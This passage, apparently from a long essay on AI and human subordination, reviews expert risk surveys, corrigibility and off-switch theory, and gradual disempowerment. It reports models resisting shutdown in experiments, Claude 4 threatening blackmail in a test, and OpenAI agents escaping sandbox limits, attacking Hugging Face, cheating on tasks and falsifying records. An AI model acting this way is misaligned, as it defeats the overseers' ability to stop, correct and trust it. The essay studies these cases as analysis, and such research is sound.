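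Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers surveyed answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2 per cent chance and a 17 per cent chance of extinction would call for much the same policy. Another pointed out that some of the low estimates may assume that governments will restrain AI, in which case they are no argument against restraint.

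For the subject of subordination the main trouble is the word "or". If E is extinction and D is permanent disempowerment without extinction, the question asks for

P(E or D) = P(E) + P(D)

since the two cannot both happen. A researcher who answers 10 per cent may think that nearly all of the danger is extinction, or nearly all of it is disempowerment. The wording also leaves unclear whether comfortable life under a kind machine would be "severe" enough to count, and it fits rule by a few owners no better than Sienicki and Sienicki's definition does. The 10 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of subordination, and could be too high or too low for that purpose.

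Results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 people) | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,489 people) | 10% | 18.2% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | 40–60% range | 50.5% |

People who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are not typical, and researchers who answer a long survey about the future of AI may not be either. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round framed its questions. A more open question can give very different results. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only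 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the 10 per cent, because someone can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about other things.

AI Impacts found much the same when it asked researchers about specific scenarios for the next thirty years. Eighty-three per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would spread false information, roughly 70 per cent were as concerned that authoritarian rulers would use it to control their populations, and 46 per cent were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. On this evidence, researchers worry more about people using AI to control others than about AI itself taking control.

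Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

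*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. Under its demanding standard, general AI must be better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The panel's median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Halving the 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. That is still high enough to concern anyone who cares about later generations, but the heads of AI companies expect such AI much sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that disagreement between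 experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a forecast about authoritarianism, which is closer to subordination than any question about extinction. Experts see a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. When the question assumes nothing about AI, the median forecaster expects little change.

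Nobody can check a single probability for a unique event the way they can check a weather forecaster's record over many days. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a reissue of the survey from which Torresen took the one-in-three figure, presents its numbers as a gauge of perception, not as well-founded predictions. That seems the right way to read all of these surveys. They show that concern about losing control extends well beyond a few campaigners, and that experts disagree too much for either sceptics or pessimists to claim a consensus.

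### Where capability has overtaken the sceptics

One sceptical argument, that general AI is too remote to think about, has weakened. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task within 45 years. By the end of 2024, the estimate was 18 years, so it had fallen by 27 years in about eight years.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, offers a measure that doesn't depend on opinion. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, at under four minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. If d is the time the horizon takes to double, a horizon of h hours grows after t days to

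h × 2^(t/d)

In METR's January figures, the doubling time was 89 days measured since 2024 and about 196 days measured since 2019. In a year, 16 hours would grow to about 58 hours (a week and a half of work) at the slower rate, or about 275 hours (nearly seven weeks) at the faster one.

There are good reasons not to rely on the longer figure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, which makes them easier to score than the work of a water board. A success rate of one half is also a low standard for government.

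According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a newer report on whether AI is speeding up its own development. They concluded in November that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. If so, sceptics can no longer treat AI that speeds up AI research as pure speculation. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't verify the estimate, and METR needs the company's cooperation to get access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

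Researchers still disagree about how far today's AI falls short of general AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22 per cent said that general AI already exists, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the answers differ enough to suggest that people mean different things by "general AI".

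Samuel's claim that a computer does only what somebody has told it how to do no longer accurately describes how AI works. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power has held up much better, because time horizons and test scores don't measure how much authority people have given AI systems. A system that can do seven weeks of an engineer's work still doesn't govern anyone unless it gains control of the pumps, either because someone connects it or because it breaks in, and people can no longer disconnect it.

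## Can people keep the power to overrule machines abler than themselves?

Much of the disagreement so far depends on whether people could still disconnect such a system. A machine that people can always overrule is a tool, however clever it is, so it could not be the ruler that Sparrow fears or a guardian in the full sense. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary controls to keep working, while people who fear superintelligence expect them to fail once a machine is better than its overseers at planning and persuasion. Only Forethought's worry applies whether or not the controls work, because a plotter wants machines that obey.

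### What being in control involves

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. The outcome must not be inevitable, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Luck doesn't count either, so someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the draw.

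On this account, control requires four things:

- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, again and again.
- They have "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the system they rely on pursue compatible goals.

The parliament in the water example could have a working off switch and still lack control. Its gauges might be wrong, it might debate too slowly to respond to a flood, or it might have nobody who could run the pumps by hand.

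Control also comes in levels and always belongs to a particular person or group. A country could lose control of its water timetable but keep control of its budget, and a ruling council could have control while the river towns did not. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court. Their idea of control is therefore broader than the usual one, which covers only control over AI systems.

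Under this definition, a slave with an indulgent master might count as being in control, because he sets goals and mostly achieves them. That is a problem for anyone who accepts Pettit's account of freedom, which treats such a slave as unfree. He can't reliably achieve anything his master opposes, above all an end to his enslavement. So to test whether people are subordinate to a machine, we should check whether they can change or stop it.

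A machine is corrigible if it lets people overrule it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, recalls four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The last requirement matters most to later generations, because a machine that designed its own replacement would have to give it a working off switch.

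### Why a machine might resist being stopped

The standard argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on has a well-known illustration by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it "if you're dead". Thorstad sets out the general argument in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
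2. Systems with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

The argument depends on assuming that the system chooses actions by how well they serve its goals, knows that somebody might switch it off, and has some way to prevent that.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a version of this. In a simple case, suppose that someone will press the off button with probability g if the machine leaves it alone, and with a lower probability f if the machine interferes. Let V_on and V_off be the values, measured by the machine's own goals, of what happens if it stays on and if it goes off. Interfering then improves its prospects by

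(g − f) × (V_on − V_off)

A machine that expects to do even slightly better by staying on has an incentive to interfere with its off button, and it will do so if interfering has no downside. The theorem also implies that a machine that would do better by being off will press the button itself, which makes it useless.

Thorstad's main objection is that a system can have several goals at once. Staying on may help with one of them and defeat another, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can tell what the system will do without knowing what its goals are and how much each one matters to it, and the three-step argument leaves this out. Thorstad compares the machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

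The request also gives the machine information, because a person who urgently asks for a shutdown has probably noticed something wrong. A machine that cared about the outcome would therefore lower its estimate of V_on, perhaps to below V_off. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care so little about people that it carried on after an emphatic warning. Thorstad thinks a machine that sometimes disobeys is a long way from being that bad.

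That is a good reply to people who are quick to conclude that a disobedient machine would cause human extinction, but it is less comforting about life under a kind machine. A system that had managed a country's water supply well for fifty years might care a great deal about the people who drink the water, and might think an order to stop was a mistake by a parliament that no longer understood the pumps. Its concern for people's welfare would then be a reason to refuse. It would stop only if it respected their decisions, including bad ones. The comparison with the dog also assumes that the one giving the order knows more than the one receiving it, but a machine abler than people would often know more than they did.

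Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make another argument, based on how systems are trained. Training shapes a system's behaviour in the situations it meets, but many different goals would have produced the same behaviour there. They assume the system is equally likely to have learned any of those goals. In a new situation, shutting down leads to one fixed outcome while staying on can leave many open, so one can construct cases in which most of the goals favour staying on.

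Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. Current models carry lessons from one situation to another, so he seems right that the mathematics proves little about them. But the lessons they carry over aren't always the ones their trainers intended.

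### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes building machines that don't assume their goals are correct. *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), models this idea as a game between one human and one robot. The robot's purpose is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

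Let U be the action's value to the human, with a value of zero if the robot is off. A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, where E stands for the average over everything it considers possible. Without the human, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The first quantity is never less than the second:

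E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. If the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose a robot in charge of a reservoir plans to drain it for repairs before the dry season. It estimates a 0.6 probability that draining is worth +10 to the towns and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting for a reliable human, who would stop the draining if it were harmful, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone even though nobody has ordered it to obey.

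Now raise the probability of a good result to 0.95. Acting alone is worth 8.5, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9.5. But humans make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if the human errs in fewer than about 9.5 per cent of cases. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

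| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate below which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | about 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | none |

In the first row, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth zero. In the last row, waiting is never better than acting, and is as good only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of what people want will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

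They don't always regard that as a fault. A toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car shouldn't be given an off switch. But a machine far abler than people might come to see everyone as it would see that toddler, and it might be right that they choose worse than it does. The robot in the game defers because it can learn something from human judgment, whereas people who want to govern themselves want the last word even when their judgment adds nothing. The game helps to explain why Rost rated the corrigibility of a superintelligent authority as unsolved.

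A machine may also be overconfident, and so bypass its overseer in the kind of case for which people wanted one. Suppose that the reservoir robot puts the chance of a good result at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.6, and that the human errs in 15 per cent of cases. The robot calculates that waiting for the human is worth about 7.9 and acting is worth 8.5, so it acts. With a 0.6 chance of a good result, acting is actually worth −2, while waiting would have been worth 3.9.

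A robot with no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them, so making it as unsure as possible doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A company that sells such machines would therefore have a reason to make them more decisive than is safe.

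Later work still assumes that the human can err. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants. When her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

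A machine's incentive to defer may also weaken over time. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. As a machine learned about people by watching them, it would become less uncertain about what they want, and its incentive to wait for their decision would shrink, disappearing if the uncertainty did. By the fourth generation, a machine might have lost the good reasons it had for deferring to the first.

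Another approach is to make a machine indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to do almost as well as possible in whatever time they had, while showing almost no preference between shorter and longer games. Thorstad objects that this indifference hurts performance, because an agent would prolong the game only about half the time, however many more coins it could collect by doing so. He calls the lost performance a "safety tax", and thinks that whether to accept it depends on how often machines really resist shutdown.

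### Whether today's models accept shutdown

In the most comprehensive test, as Thorstad recounts it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

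The high figures look less alarming given that the models had a task to finish and at first nobody had told them that shutdown took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This fits better with confusion about which instruction took priority than with an attempt to survive.

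Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that future models probably will too, unless developers intervene. He denies that this makes resistance likely in a catastrophe. He rightly notes that the mathematics test involved no serious harm and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. But a low rate matters more when a company runs many copies, because if 2 per cent of 10,000 agents don't stop, 200 keep running. The mathematics test also left out the hardest case in the off-switch game, in which a machine has good reason to think that the person giving the order is wrong.

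### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest evidence from outside such experiments is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task). In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems.

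Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

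Much of this fits the argument that goals lead machines to means nobody chose for them. No person told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they kept looking for some way to pass. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Like the overconfident reservoir robot, the agents caused harm by acting on a false belief that they could have corrected by asking.

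The agents did not put their own survival first, however. METR found that some took part in experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget left. This is consistent with the argument about goals, which treats survival only as a means, but it complicates the picture of a single robot guarding its off switch, because stopping one of these agents would not have stopped the project.

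Some of the agents did defer, but to another agent rather than a human. One agent hesitated because it recognised that it should not harm real systems. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. This confusion cannot arise in the off-switch game, which has one human, whose signals the robot never mistakes for anyone else's. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began because the models had been trained to work in teams and applied what they learned to new situations. Thorstad is right, then, that models apply old lessons to new situations, but OpenAI had not intended them to apply this one here.

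People did stop the agents, by fairly ordinary means. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest, and some of those agents waited for their access to come back. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI began to stop the tests, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found one leftover version and shut that down on 29 July.

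The failure came earlier, in what Chin and colleagues call the control loop. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took another 23 days to block the activity altogether. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The off switch worked, but as Wiener had predicted in 1960, people were slow to learn that they needed it.

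Learning what had happened was difficult too. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records METR studied had falsified some entry about their own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but human investigators depend on the same records. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. People were already relying on machines to report on other machines, though none of them was superintelligent. METR says it saw no sign that the copies of Sol lied, but can't rule it out.

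OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for the worst cases. Automatic shutdown is a sensible response to machines that act faster than people, but it gives part of the power to overrule them to another automatic system, which people must also be able to correct.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it is evidence that capable agents can get out of an enclosure their makers trusted. It is weaker evidence about systems in ordinary use, because in later tests the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI restored the instructions and software setup of its public ChatGPT product. The incident also doesn't establish whether people could stop a system that had foreseen the shutdown and prepared for it.

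### What would settle the question

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation to answer both questions, which could take weeks or months. METR also could not run its own experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

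It would be most useful to learn how equally persistent agents respond to a direct order to stop. The order would have to come from a person they recognised as entitled to give it, include a clear reason, and arrive in the middle of a long task, when they had some way to avoid obeying. The agents should have good grounds to think some of the orders mistaken. If each new generation of models obeyed even those orders, and outside researchers could trace the obedience to something in the training, we would have good reason to expect more capable machines to remain tools. If agents still resisted clear orders, or resisted more as models became more capable, Thorstad's objection would be much weaker.

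A machine much abler than its examiners might recognise the test and obey only while it lasted. Researchers would then need evidence of why the machine obeyed, and they would have to get it without relying on the machine's own account. Even if the machine always stopped when told to, a country may be unable to do without it after switching it off, which is the difficulty Minsky raised.

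## Can people lose control without anyone taking it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could become dependent on machines in the way Minsky feared, even if no machine ever refused an order. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over civilization through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI. Each transfer may be sensible and give the people who make it exactly what they wanted.

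The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also influence institutions just by being needed. A government has a reason to keep its workers healthy because they pay its taxes, and a company has a reason to please customers because they have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it. If institutions stopped needing people, the deliberate kind would weaken too, because a strike does little harm to an employer if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

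### How institutions could stop needing people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national income, and workers have received about 60 per cent of that income for more than a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, which would leave few such jobs.

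Workers might get little warning before their wages fall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for years while some tasks still need people, then collapse shortly before machines can do the last of them. Rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules for their staff, and they face few equivalent costs for AI. Students won't spend ten years learning a profession that they expect machines to take over, so the profession may run short of people before the machines are ready, and employers then have to use the machines anyway.

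People might still live well on shares or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people's wealth grows while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. This is harder to believe, since it requires businesses that have stopped serving even their owners. But owning capital may protect people less than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

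Culture has depended on people because stories, customs and beliefs could spread only through them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might eventually spread without needing healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The example is rather weak because people did most of the spreading, and did it because Sydney fascinated them.

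A culture can also flourish and lose influence at the same time. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate work and reach larger audiences than before, but their peoples remain marginal in the states that govern them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions, and it also gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. The earlier comparison with oil states showed what can happen when a state depends less on taxpayers, and Forethought's coup scenarios showed what can happen when it depends less on soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern to the law. Officials now apply laws with some discretion, and citizens can read most laws. If AI systems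 drafted and interpreted legislation, it could become so intricate that people would need an AI system to find out what it required of them.

### Why one loss speeds up another

These institutions can correct one another, as when a state regulates a market or public opinion restrains a state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both the law and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could do the same, and the resulting laws and attitudes would bring it more money to spend on influence.

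A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Like the token tax, state payments funded by taxes on AI would make people depend on the state more than it depends on them. A state that can keep AI propaganda away from its citizens can also decide what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help them check officials, but it would make the state more vulnerable to any person or AI that shapes voters' opinions.

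This can happen without a hostile machine or a conspiracy. A company lobbies against a regulation to protect its profits, a government subsidises AI to keep up with a rival, and someone who loves a chatbot defends the relationship when others disapprove. Every AI system involved could be doing what its user asked. Aligning individual systems better would not prevent people from losing control, so Kulveit and colleagues think the problem needs its own research.

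Their strongest claim is that the loss of control would be global and permanent, and might end in extinction. They explain in detail why people's influence would shrink. They say less about why people could never regain it, though the claim of permanence depends on that.

### A ministry that hands over its work

An invented example shows how returning control to people could become very difficult. In the water ministry of the country with the river towns, new officials begin as advisers and estimate how much water there will be and who needs it. After some years they become drafters and turn the minister's choices into rules. The most experienced officials decide individual claims, such as a farmer's request for extra water in a dry month.

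The ministry first lets an AI system give the advice, and the forecasts improve. Ten years later it hands over the drafting, and ten years after that the decisions. Suppose that people would need two years to relearn advising, four to relearn drafting and six to relearn deciding, and that no government stays in office for more than eight years. Any one of these skills could come back within a single government's time, provided that the AI went on doing the rest. But nobody can learn to draft without having advised, or to decide without having drafted, so a complete return takes

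T = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 years

After the second handover, a complete return would still have taken six years, which one government could manage. The third handover looks no more drastic than the others, but after it no single government could complete the return.

Farmers' own software now files a claim every few minutes, so there are far more claims than people could read, and the rules run to thousands of pages. To have people make the decisions again, the ministry would also have to return to simpler rules and persuade everybody to file fewer claims. The figure of twelve years also holds only if there is still somebody who can teach. Thirty years after the first handover, most of the officials who once gave advice have retired.

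*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this kind of decline a "capacity cascade". Visible crises repeatedly draw money and experts away from slow, preventive work until an institution has too few experts to recover. Rebuilding then competes for money with an AI system that already does the job, and an institution that compares the costs year by year never begins. In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and no observations support them.

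Sahoo explains why an institution would be unwilling to recover, not why it would be unable to. The country's parties could agree on a twelve-year plan and keep to it, as countries have done with large dams and railways. They could also borrow experts from a neighbour, if the neighbour had kept any. The ministry's loss is therefore not yet permanent by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard. But people remain subordinate for as long as they can't get the agreement or the experts.

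### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Direct evidence about this process is scarce, partly because most of it lies in the future. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for an early, individual form of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" in so far as any of these holds:

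1. They have false beliefs about the world.
2. They judge what is good or right by values that aren't really their own.
3. They act in ways that don't fit what they value.

For example, someone may have to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife against her own values. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

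A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

| What the ratings measured | Share of conversations |
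|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about software | under 1% |

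In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that conspirators were following them, or wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word. Some users regretted sending the messages and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

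Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. Approval fell well below average when they had visibly acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. This supports one part of the case for gradual disempowerment, since a company that trained its models to please users might unintentionally make the problem worse. However, in a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, the scoring model that Anthropic uses in training did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

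The measurements are rough. The larger model's ratings came within one step of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale one step can separate "moderate" from "severe". The data cover a single assistant. Sharma and McCain worked for the company that makes it when they did the study, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

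It is also difficult to get from conversations to people. If p is the rate per conversation and every conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that a user has at least one bad conversation in n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.076 per cent of conversations go badly, and these are spread randomly among users who each have 500 conversations a year, about 32 per cent of users would have at least one bad conversation in a year. If the bad conversations all belong to a small group for whom half of all conversations go badly, the same rate would mean that about 0.15 per cent of users were affected. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so we can't tell from their data which case is closer to the truth.

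Drawing conclusions about society from individuals is even harder, because situational disempowerment and subordination can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, a woman in the river towns who knows that her vote changes nothing, but casts it anyway out of principle, is fully empowered. Conversely, many citizens of a free country may hold false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' work expresses the people's values less well. This is plausible, but the analysis of 1.5 million conversations does not test it.

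### Whether people lose their skills

Medical studies come closer to the ministry's problem, because they can test whether experts still do well after the machine is gone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the clinics began using AI routinely and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The odds of finding one were about 31 per cent lower in the later examinations (odds ratio 0.69).

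The result is worrying but inconclusive. Every doctor in the study had started using AI, so there was no comparison group, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Sánchez classes it as a signal from a single study, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

A Norwegian trial designed to detect deskilling in doctors who use AI did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

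| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

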